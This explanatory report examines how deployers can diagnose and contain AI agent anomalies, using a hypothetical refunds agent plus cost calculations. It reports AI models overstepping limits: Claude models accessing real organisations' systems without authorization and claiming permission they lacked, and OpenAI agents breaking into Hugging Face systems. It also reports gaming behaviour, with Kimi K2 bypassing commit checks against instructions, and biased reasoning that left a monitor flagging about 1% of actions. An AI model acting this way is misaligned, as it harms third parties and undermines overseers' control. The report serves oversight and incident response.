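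*If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a harmful act as misalignment only if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent, and otherwise calls it a mistake. (This report's definition is broader and also includes a model that accepts unintended harms without that awareness.) The post lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The models had been given conflicting instructions to finish some math problems and to allow the shutdown, and the behavior disappeared once researchers made clear which instruction took priority.

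*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, uses a two-step method in six test environments. Researchers look for possible explanations in the model's written reasoning, then test them by changing the environment. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a program, but existing errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, contrary to its instructions, the model bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors.

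The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised anyone else to skip the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers concluded that the cause was something like laziness. To test whether the model would hide the shortcut, they then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It didn't hide the shortcut, but they treat this as weak evidence because the model may have noticed the test or not understood it.

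An engineer could copy this at the retailer. If the agent searches other customers' files to settle difficult claims, it will probably do so less often when the claims are easy. If it doesn't know the privacy rule, it will probably get the rule wrong when the engineer asks what a human colleague ought to do.

Investigators disagree more about what to assume when these tests are inconclusive than about the tests themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI scheming outside the laboratory, instructs its classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This default is sensible for a public count, which would otherwise include many software faults. It suits the retailer less well, because the engineers still have to decide what to let a possibly misaligned agent do tomorrow. The paper also predicts that incompetence will become a less plausible explanation for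 such behavior as models improve.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic had far better access than any deployer and still revised its first explanation. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking abilities and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

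In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The models had mostly written that their targets were part of the exercise, and the newest one had stopped once it recognized that its target was real. But Anthropic criticized how far one model had gone and warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure and that the newest model had decided to stop.

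On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company had limited its first analysis because it wanted to publish quickly. By September 9 it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity.

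The most worrying model was Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Investigators showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

The investigators then edited the transcript and let the model continue from there, a method called resampling. They added evidence that the internet was real just before the point where the model had committed to its harmful plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried out the plan in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. If the model had acted because it believed nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it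 carry out the plan less often.

An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated alternative. Reminders of the task's limits also helped, but only briefly. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

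Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning, and 27% of the time when told that the operators would not read its reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Resampling undercut the most reassuring part of the July account, in which the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. When the investigators reran it from the moment it recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. In other reruns, which began after its assigned target had become unavailable, they gave the model an approved way to abandon the task if its environment had failed. It gave up within four turns every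 time, so part of the original problem may have been that it had no permitted way to stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It recognized that its target was real but assumed it had permission. When given more evidence that the company was real, it still engaged the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read from the system. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. When questioned, the model said 75% of the time that it had authorization. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one.

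Anthropic also used interpretability tools to examine the models' internal activity, including one that turns this activity into a written description. Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the description suggested that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. It says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although the events of July give some reason to doubt that evidence. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more convincing because they don't depend on the model describing itself honestly, although the edited scenes could be unrealistic in ways that affected the results.

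The company then searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder versions appeared during training but didn't become more common as it went on. Anthropic had left some exercises in respecting boundaries out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and it now thinks this probably contributed. In October 2026 OpenAI also described cases of agent misbehavior that it could not satisfactorily explain.

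Operational failure was part of the cause, since the incidents would not have happened without the misconfiguration. The July post was wrong to treat it as an alternative to misalignment. Outsiders still weigh the two differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mostly blames the outside partner that built all four tests and weak controls around such testing. It adds that almost no other developer could afford a search on this scale. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to conduct its own investigation.

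Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The retailer, like any company that has an AI monitor reviewing its agents, could run its monitor with and without the reasoning and look closely at sessions where the flags differ.

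### How well software finds the failing step

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the agent that made this error was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. The three experts who labeled the failures by hand needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. At that pace, labeling the retailer's 38 flagged sessions would take about 17 hours.

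Scores on that benchmark have since improved. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that traces which earlier steps each step depended on. It found the exact step in 46.0% of failures from automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% of those from a hand-built team.

Longer transcripts are much harder. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. The FALAT method, using a smaller model, found the exact step in 2.8% of them, and the paper's own method found it in 24.1%. On a 200-case sample, the paper's method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, both stronger models. Human annotators working separately chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were over 20 steps apart more than a third of the time. Some of the software's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases with no agreed answer.

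Naming the responsible component is easier than finding the responsible step, but less informative. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of one group of failures and the right step in only 7%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the labeled step's position in the transcript can distort step scores, so it compares each method with a guess based on position alone.

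Better logs help more than reruns do. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator either the agents' outputs alone or the full record, including instructions, inputs and system settings. It found the faulty step 17% of the time with outputs alone and 30% of the time with the full record. Letting it rerun parts of the session added only three more percentage points. A retailer that logs what the agent did but not what it read will therefore find it much harder to locate the faulty step.

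*SIRCA* (2026) notes that it is also hard to use reruns to separate the origin of an error from its later effects. If the agent copies the wrong customer number at step 3 and uses it at step 9, correcting either step prevents the needless lookup, even though the error began at step 3. The retailer could use these tools to suggest a few steps for a person to read first, but not to identify which of the four causes is responsible, because any of them could lead the agent to open the wrong record. Most of the tools were also built to study failed tasks, whereas the refunds agent usually completes the refund correctly.

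### What a deployer can test without the weights

The retailer can run all the tests in the opening table without the model's weights if it has kept the necessary records. Aditya and Gerson didn't need access to the models' internals for any of their investigations, but they chose open-weight models because closed providers' interfaces permit fewer methods.

With a closed model, the retailer sees less of the agent's reasoning, so it has fewer leads to test. It can edit a customer's letter or a search result and let the agent continue, but it may not be able to rewrite the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic did in some of its experiments. If the evidence points to the model, the retailer can show the provider which version is affected, which edits stop the behavior and how often it recurs. Only the provider can look for the cause in the model's training.

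## Comparing the expected cost of pausing, escalating and watching

The refunds agent handles about 417 sessions an hour, so the retailer has to choose a setting for it well before the slower tests finish. Decision theory offers a simple way to compare the options. The retailer estimates what an hour of each policy would cost under each possible cause, then weights those costs by how likely the causes are:

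C = r + Σ (p × h × s)

Here C is the expected hourly cost of a policy, and r is what the policy itself costs, such as wages for staff who cover the agent's work. For each cause, p is its probability, h is the harm an unrestricted agent would do in an hour, and s is the share of that harm the policy leaves in place. The Σ adds up p × h × s for the four causes.

Rabanser et al. and Pan et al. define risk in much the same way, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. But Rabanser et al.'s severity scale runs only from 0.25 to 1, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest. Estimates in dollars allow a much wider range.

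Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer estimates the harm at $200 an hour for a bug, $3,000 for an attack, $50 for a data shift and $40,000 for misalignment. The misalignment figure is highest because a misaligned agent with access to payments and the whole customer database could do much more harm than reading addresses. That figure is an average over many hours in which nothing serious would happen and a few in which the harm would be extreme.

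| Cause | Probability | Harm per hour | Expected harm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 55% | $200 | $110 |
| Attack | 20% | $3,000 | $600 |
| Data shift | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| Misalignment | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $2,720 |

Leaving the agent unrestricted while people watch it therefore costs $2,720 an hour. Misalignment is the least likely cause, but it accounts for nearly three quarters of that total. The comparison leaves out the cost of the investigation itself because it is about the same under every policy.

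A full pause costs $1,500 an hour, or about $3.60 for each session that human staff handle instead. The calculation assumes that a pause prevents all further harm.

In restricted mode, the agent can open only the record attached to the order, and a person approves each payment. Suppose the approvals and the failed gift returns cost $400 an hour, and 5% of the harm from each cause still occurs. The total is 400 + 0.05 × 2,720, or $536 an hour, which makes restricted mode much cheaper than the other two options.

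### Why near-certainty of a bug changes so little

After the replay test, the probabilities were 89% for a bug, 4% for an attack, 2% for a data shift and 5% for misalignment. Based on the unrounded figures, the expected cost is now about $2,320 an hour for running unrestricted and about $516 for restricted mode. The ranking is unchanged.

The 5% chance that the anomaly is not a bug now accounts for 87% of the expected harm. An engineer who dismissed a $1,500 pause as absurd because the anomaly is almost certainly a bug that costs $200 an hour would overlook this harm. The replay reduced the expected harm of an attack from $600 an hour to about $120, but it did not reduce the harm from misalignment.

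How unlikely would misalignment have to be before running was cheaper than pausing? At the first-hour probabilities, the other three causes average $758 of harm an hour. If they keep the same proportions to each other, a full pause beats running when

758 × (1 − p) + 40,000 × p > 1,500

which happens once p, the probability of misalignment, exceeds about 1.9%. After the replay, the other causes are milder on average and the break-even rises to about 3.0%, still below the 5% estimate.

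Many managers would find it strange to stop a useful system over a 2% risk, and doctors are similarly reluctant to treat a disease when its probability is low. Medicine calls the break-even point the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) compared calculated thresholds for one form of tuberculosis with doctors' intuitive ones. Most of the calculated thresholds were 2% to 3%, while most doctors gave thresholds of 20% to 50%.

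One explanation de Rooij and colleagues consider is that doctors count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. A manager who pauses a healthy agent is in a similar position, because complaints arrive the same afternoon, whereas a leak might not come to light for months. The gap between intuition and the formula is a good reason to calculate the threshold before an incident, though it doesn't prove intuition wrong, since the formula can leave out real pressures such as a shortage of hospital beds.

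The threshold also depends heavily on how bad the disease could get. In a study of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, the threshold was about 80% for stable inpatients and 3.4% for unstable ones. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly and the alternative diagnoses are less urgent. For the same reasons, the retailer may need to act on possible misalignment even when another cause is more likely.

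### How much harm does restricted mode leave?

The 5% figure for restricted mode is the weakest assumption in the calculation. It may be reasonable for a bug, since a broken search filter doesn't look for another way to reach a record. But a misaligned agent might work around the restrictions, for example by drafting misleading summaries so that the person approving payments accepts ones they should refuse.

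Suppose a misaligned agent keeps half its capacity for harm, while the 5% figure still holds for the other causes. Restricted mode then costs

400 + 0.05 × 720 + 0.5 × 2,000 = $1,436

an hour, only $64 less than a full pause. If the agent keeps more than about 53% of its capacity, the pause is cheaper. The restriction also has to be tighter when misalignment is more likely. At a 10% probability, the pause becomes cheaper once the agent keeps 27% of its capacity, and at 20% the figure is 13%.

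Instructions alone may not achieve this. In Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, a notice forbidding access reduced the intrusions but didn't end them. The retailer should enforce the limits in the tools and have someone try to get around them before it relies on the $536 figure.

### What the agent does while people decide

Escalation provides information and has no hourly cost of its own in this comparison, so its cost depends on the agent's setting during the review. A six-hour review costs $16,320 if the agent is unrestricted, $9,000 if it is paused and $3,216 if it is in restricted mode. An escalation procedure is incomplete until it names one of these settings as the default.

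Waymo's robotaxis showed what can happen when a system has no workable default while it waits for human help. On December 20, 2025, a power outage knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

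Asking for confirmation failed here because the same outage affected all the cars at once, so their requests arrived together. It may be sensible for one car at one intersection. The company supplied a default only during the crisis, when, Smart Cities Dive reports, it told the fleet to pull over and park. The publication also reports that a software update would let the cars cross such intersections "more decisively".

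The retailer could create a similar queue. If a person must approve opening the second record for every gift return, and each approval takes two minutes, 1,450 gift returns in a day would take about 48 hours of staff time. The retailer therefore has to decide what happens to a request that nobody answers. It could let the request lapse after half an hour, leave the record closed, and tell the customer that the refund will take longer.

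### When a review is worth the delay

The value of information is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that for a risk-neutral decision-maker, this is usually the expected gain in money.

If the retailer knew the cause for certain, it would leave the agent running for a bug ($200 an hour) or a data shift ($50), restrict it for an attack ($550), and pause it for misalignment ($1,500). Weighted by the first-hour probabilities, these costs average $305 an hour, compared with $536 for restricted mode when the cause is unknown. Knowing the cause would therefore save an average of $231 for every hour the choice remains in force.

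Suppose the six-hour review also costs $1,200 in staff time. If the agent is in restricted mode during the review, the delay adds no cost, because the retailer would have chosen that setting anyway. A perfect verdict would recover the $1,200 if the retailer used it to choose the agent's setting for about the next five hours. If the agent runs unrestricted during the review, the delay adds about $13,100, and the retailer would have to use the verdict for the next 62 hours to break even. Reviewers make mistakes, so both periods are minimums.

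Knowing the cause is worth more when containment is doubtful. If a misaligned agent keeps half its capacity for harm in restricted mode, this information is worth $1,131 an hour, nearly five times as much.

Information has value for a decision only if different possible findings would favor different actions. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proves this for an agent whose plan has broken down and which can spend resources measuring the damage before acting. Tewari tested the result on simulated problems, not on deployed agents, but the same logic applies to them.

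By this standard, the replay test had no value for choosing among the three policies. If the rise had not returned, restricted mode would still have been the cheapest, at $556 an hour. The engineers needed the replay to find and repair the fault, but they had no reason to leave the agent unrestricted while waiting for it.

A less accurate test could be more useful if it specifically detects misalignment. Suppose the retailer has no restricted mode, and a test detects misalignment 80% of the time and wrongly reports it 10% of the time. If the probability of misalignment starts at 5%, a positive result raises it to about 30% and a negative result lowers it to 1.2%. The break-even probability is 1.9%, so the retailer would pause after a positive result and keep running after a negative one. If the probability starts at 10%, even a negative result leaves it at 2.4%, so the retailer should pause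 whatever the result. This test can change the decision only when the starting probability is between about 0.24% and 8%, a range calculated with the method de Rooij and colleagues describe for medical tests.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) makes a similar point about software that predicts when an agent will fail and restarts it. Restarting can be a mistake even when the prediction is correct, because the new attempt may also fail and has less of the budget left. A modest signal can be more useful than an accurate one if it settles a few decisions with large consequences.

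An analyst who has to decide whether to involve senior colleagues can use a threshold from Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. The paper is about a small AI model handing work to a larger one, but the costs have the same structure. Ignoring the cost of further work by the junior party, it should escalate when its probability of being right is below

q − γ / L

where q is the reviewer's probability of being right, γ is the cost of escalating, and L is the cost of a wrong decision. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, a $1,200 review and a $20,000 mistake, the analyst should escalate when less than 84% confident. If a mistake costs only $4,000, the threshold falls to 60%.

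The formula assumes that the reviewer is as reliable on hard cases as on easy ones, which is optimistic. It also needs well-calibrated probabilities. Shaikh shows that the excess cost depends on how closely the stated confidence matches the real success rate, and that confident mistakes do the most damage. An analyst who is 89% sure that a bug caused the anomaly could easily make such a mistake by treating that figure as the probability that the agent is safe to leave running.

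The analyst can keep investigating after asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing one piece of information and can search for it or ask a person who may be slow to reply. Each search might find the information before the person replies. If asking has little downside, the best policy is to ask at once and keep searching until another search is no longer worthwhile.

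### When to stop collecting evidence

Statisticians study how long to keep collecting evidence as a problem of optimal stopping. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the evidence so far. *Bayesian sequential change diagnosis* (Dayanik, Goulding and Poor, 2007) applies the idea to a factory in which one of several components may fail. The manager has to detect the drop in quality and identify the component responsible.

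Their model penalizes each period between the failure and the alarm, a false alarm, and blaming the wrong component. Waiting improves the diagnosis but delays the alarm. The best rule is to update the probability of each cause after every observation, and stop when naming one cause has a lower expected penalty than continuing. Each cause has its own region of probabilities in which to stop and name it, and the size of that region depends on the penalties for the possible mistakes.

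If the retailer treats misalignment as a bug and leaves the agent running, it risks losing $40,000 an hour, while treating a bug as misalignment leads at most to an unnecessary pause. It should therefore require much stronger evidence to close the case as a bug than to treat it as possible misalignment.

In the factory model, the manager raises the alarm and names the cause at the same time, so speed and accuracy conflict sharply. The retailer can avoid much of that conflict by restricting the agent in the first hour and diagnosing the cause afterwards.

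### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows whether the probability of misalignment is 5% or whether the harm is $40,000 an hour, and published research doesn't supply these numbers. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), some studies measure whether agents stop when they should and others measure the harm agents do outside their task, but no study measures both.

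The retailer can respond by using ranges. Under the 5% assumption, restricted mode is better than running whenever the expected harm exceeds $421 an hour, and better than a full pause whenever it is below $22,000. That range is wide enough that a sceptic who puts misalignment at 0.5% and a worried colleague who puts it at 30% would both choose restricted mode. They can do so without settling their disagreement, but they need to agree on how well the restriction works. If a misaligned agent keeps half its capacity for harm, restricted mode costs over $6,400 an hour under the worried colleague's estimate, and the pause is clearly better.

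The retailer could also set limits on errors instead of guessing probabilities. *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum* (2023) covers methods of this kind, which build on the cumulative sums used earlier to detect the rise. The user chooses how many false alarms to tolerate, and the method keeps the worst-case delay in detection as short as possible within that limit. Diagnosis becomes much more complex than detection when there is no prior information about when the change happened, according to *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022). These methods also need a statistical description of the data under each possible cause. The retailer could write one for a broken filter but would struggle to write one for misalignment.

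The hourly figures are also based on the assumption that the change is real. If each of the retailer's roughly weekly false alarms led to a six-hour pause, the pauses would cost $468,000 a year, compared with about $125,000 for restricted mode. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for AI-controlled robots, calculates a break-even false-alarm rate by dividing the savings from stopping real failures early by the extra cost of a false alarm. Above that rate, it is better never to intervene. A retailer near its own break-even rate could raise the alarm threshold or choose a cheaper first response.

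### Harm that nobody can undo

An hourly average suits costs that build up steadily, such as wages, but it fits a data leak badly. The $40,000 average could mean that an agent loses $40,000 every hour, which the retailer would notice and stop. It could also mean that an agent has a 1% chance each hour of a $4 million leak, which might give no warning. Pan and colleagues say the second pattern is common with agents, where most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

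The retailer can deal with this by setting a worst-case limit alongside the average cost. Suppose it decides that no incident may carry more than a 0.1% chance of such a leak. With a 5% chance of misalignment, running the agent unrestricted adds 0.05 percentage points an hour and reaches the limit in two hours. The agent can run in restricted mode for 40 hours if that mode leaves 5% of the risk, but for only four if it leaves half. Once the limit is reached, the agent has to stop, even if its average cost still looks acceptable.

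Waiting is also more valuable when an action can't be undone. Suppose the agent is due to merge thousands of duplicate customer accounts tonight, and nobody can separate them afterwards. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty. The merger gains the retailer $2,000 if the agent works and loses $28,000 if it is faulty, so merging tonight has an expected value of $500, which is better than cancelling. If the retailer could spend $300 to delay by a day and find out whether the agent is faulty, the expected value would rise to $1,600.

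Economists call the $1,100 difference quasi-option value, the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that decision-makers who ignore the chance to learn are biased towards the irreversible act, though that act can still be right if its benefits are large enough. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. The retailer should therefore merge the accounts tonight if it would learn nothing by waiting the extra day.

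Quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping choices open while learning more, usually favors pausing an agent over leaving it running to gather evidence, because a pause is much easier to reverse than a leak. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where damage can build up while governments wait for better science.

The exception is when only a running agent can supply the evidence. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field holds enough oil, and agree that needing such evidence strengthens the case for doing some of the risky activity. The retailer can replay old sessions while the agent is paused, but an attacker who changes tactics in response to the agent's replies may be visible only in live traffic. Even then, it might be enough to run the agent on a small share of sessions with dummy customer records.

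### When stopping the agent does harm

Pausing some services is dangerous. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders. Pausing an agent that watches a company's network for intruders leaves a gap in monitoring, and an attacker could deliberately cause an anomaly to trigger a pause.

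The formula still works here if the deployer includes the harm in the cost of pausing. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort scans by urgency, and a pause costs the equivalent of $30,000 an hour because urgent cases wait longer. With the retailer's other figures, a full pause would have a lower expected cost than continuing to run the agent only if misalignment were more than about 75% likely. If the hospital used the retailer's 1.9% threshold, it would make its patients less safe.

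It helps to decide in advance which of an agent's actions to restrict, rather than only whether to turn it off. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that increase with the severity of the risk, from extra logging through pausing and human confirmation to blocking the action or isolating the system. The hospital could let its agent move a scan up the queue but not down, so that a faulty agent wastes some doctors' time but can't directly delay an urgent case. The network agent could keep raising alerts but no longer close them. The retailer's agent could keep reading each order's record, but need a person's approval before paying and lose all access to bulk exports as soon as the alarm sounds.

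## Pausing first and investigating afterwards

A deployer can stop the agent whenever a serious alarm goes off and look for the cause while it is stopped. This is simpler than comparing hourly costs, because nobody has to settle whether the chance of misalignment is 2% or 5% before acting. However, false alarms will also stop the agent, and how much harm that does depends mostly on how much of the agent the deployer stops.

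### How much to stop

The retailer could stop anything from a single payment to the whole fleet, meaning every running copy of the agent.

| What stops | What keeps running | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a payment | The rest of the session | One act looks wrong and the rest looks normal |
| One session | All other sessions | A single conversation contains suspicious text |
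| One tool, such as customer search | Work that doesn't need the tool | The needless lookups all go through it |
| One customer group, such as gift returns | All other refunds | The increase is confined to that group |
| New sessions only | Sessions already open | Cutting work off midway would do damage |
| The whole fleet | Nothing | The cause could be anywhere, or the harm could be severe |

A narrow pause is cheap, but it works only if the anomaly is concentrated in the paused work. When gift returns rise to 1,450 a day, the agent handles about 60 an hour. Human staff could take those over for about $217 an hour, compared with $1,500 for a full pause. If gift returns account for 29 of the 38 needless lookups, pausing them stops most of the problem. But if a broken search filter affects every kind of session equally, the same pause stops only five or six lookups a day. The retailer should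 split the count of needless lookups by group, which takes minutes, before relying on a narrow pause.

Blocking only new sessions is the least disruptive way to stop the whole fleet. If an average session lasts 12 minutes, about 83 are open at any moment, and most will finish soon after the block begins. It's a poor choice during an attack, though, because the attacker's session is probably already open, and the attacker can keep it open by continuing to send messages.

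The deployer has to build these controls before it needs them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes tools that the company is developing to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. A retailer with a single off switch would have to stop everything to pause one agent or task.

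### What a stopped agent leaves behind

To make a refund, the agent sends the payment, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. If the agent is stopped just after sending the payment, the order still looks as if it hasn't been refunded, and the person who takes over may refund it again. The retailer can prevent this by giving every refund a unique reference, so that the payment service rejects a second payment with the same one. The retailer also needs a list of the sessions that were open when the agent was stopped. At three minutes each, checking 83 of them would take one person about four hours.

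Some of the agent's work may be waiting in other systems. If the retailer sends payments in a nightly batch, the next batch will include the refunds the agent approved before the pause. Staff should hold that batch without deleting it, since most of the refunds are probably legitimate and the rest are evidence for the investigation.

Stopping the agent doesn't cancel its credentials either. An attacker who has copied the agent's database token can use it from any computer until the retailer revokes it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. Ending every session would also clear a malicious prompt but not a poisoned memory. *SoK* lists the agent's memory, search index and software updates among the places where an attacker can gain a lasting foothold.

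The retailer should already have copied the prompt, tool versions and permissions. Pausing the agent by killing its session may erase shorter-lived evidence, such as the contents of open sessions, temporary files and the list of active credentials, whereas freezing the session preserves it. The easiest solution is to have software take a snapshot as soon as the alarm sounds. If there is no automatic snapshot and the agent is exporting customer records, the retailer should stop it immediately and accept the loss of some evidence.

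Somebody then has to check that the agent has stopped. The database, payment service and email server should show no new requests under the agent's credentials. Their records are better evidence than an empty agent log, which may only mean that the logging failed. The engineer can also try a harmless lookup with the old token and try to start a new session, both of which should fail.

OpenAI's timeline shows how long a complete stop can take. Its responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19 and had fully blocked new launches by the next day. An agent had created an administrator account at 16:48, and OpenAI did not delete it until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs.

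### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI connected the AI monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions to a system that pages staff. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This rule covers OpenAI's own research, including training and evaluations. It doesn't apply to a customer's refunds agent, but a deployer could copy it.

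Under OpenAI's rule, an activity stops if the evidence is still unclear after half an hour. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, when it usually falls on the person who wants to stop a working system.

That is a hard test to pass. In 30 minutes, the retailer's engineers could check the change log, split the lookups by account and question the agent, but they probably couldn't replay 10,000 sessions. Even the replay result, which put the probability of a bug at 89%, wouldn't clear the alarm, because a bug is a real problem. To clear it, they would need to quickly find an innocent explanation, such as duplicate log entries or a colleague's planned test.

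The events of July 19 are a good argument for a deadline. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, about five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs. Before then, OpenAI's technical report shows, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine in one of the company's computing clusters. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come before both. But the alert concerned unusual account activity, and OpenAI might not have rated it most severe at the time.

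The rule leaves much unspecified, including the total delay. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. If both steps take the full time, the activity runs for an hour. For the retailer, that would mean 417 more sessions and $2,720 of expected harm.

It's also unclear how sure the responders have to be, because the technical report says they must "conclusively determine" that the alert is false but doesn't define this. A deployer could set its own standard using the cost of a pause. Suppose a severe alert would mean $40,000 of harm an hour if it were real, and a pause costs $1,500 an hour. Pausing is then worthwhile unless the chance of a real problem is below 3.75%, so staff would have to be more than 96.25% sure that the alert is false before letting the agent continue.

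An alert may also go unanswered. Fortune (2026) described the new system as triggering an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI's own documents, the responders are responsible for pausing. In August the company was still building software to end evaluations when nobody responds. Its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

A retailer with one engineer on call should have software that responds to an alarm without waiting for the engineer to wake up. The software could put the agent into restricted mode when the alarm sounds, then pause it completely after 30 minutes unless someone cancels. Using the earlier figures, the expected cost of that half hour is $268 in restricted mode and $1,360 if the agent stays unrestricted.

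### When the provider stops the agent

A model provider may also impose a pause on a deployer. OpenAI monitors agents that run on its Astra models and can stop a conversation if the agent may have misread its instructions while doing something consequential. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists accessing or transferring sensitive data and making destructive changes as examples. A refunds agent that opens strangers' records could plausibly trigger such a stop.

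A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions or the user broke a rule. The monitor can also miss problems, so OpenAI tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

The monitor works asynchronously, reviewing the agent's actions while the agent keeps working. By the time it flags a problem, the agent may already have sent the payment, and stopping the conversation won't return the money. Someone at the retailer has to find out which actions the agent completed and reverse them where possible.

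Whether OpenAI stops the conversation depends on how the deployer's software connects to the model. In the Responses API, the main interface for agents, automatic stopping works only if the software uses at least one of three features: stored reasoning that carries over between requests, a connection that stays open (a WebSocket), or OpenAI's method of compressing long conversations. With any of these, OpenAI can tell that a new request continues a conversation it has blocked. Without them, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can send alerts, but it doesn't stop the agent. It doesn't apply this monitoring to requests made through another interface, Chat Completions.

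A deployer's engineers could easily set up the alerts, receive a test message and wrongly assume that OpenAI will stop a misbehaving agent, even though OpenAI can't do so with their type of connection. Even an alert that marks the request as paused is weak evidence that the agent stopped. The guide warns that such an alert confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the retailer has to check its own tool records to find out whether execution stopped.

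When OpenAI blocks a request, the software receives an error. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the request automatically. Many programs do this after an error, which is sensible if a server was briefly busy, but here a retry could repeat the action that the monitor flagged. If the first attempt had already paid a refund, the second might pay it again. The software should stop sending actions for that conversation, save the request numbers and tool calls, and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task.

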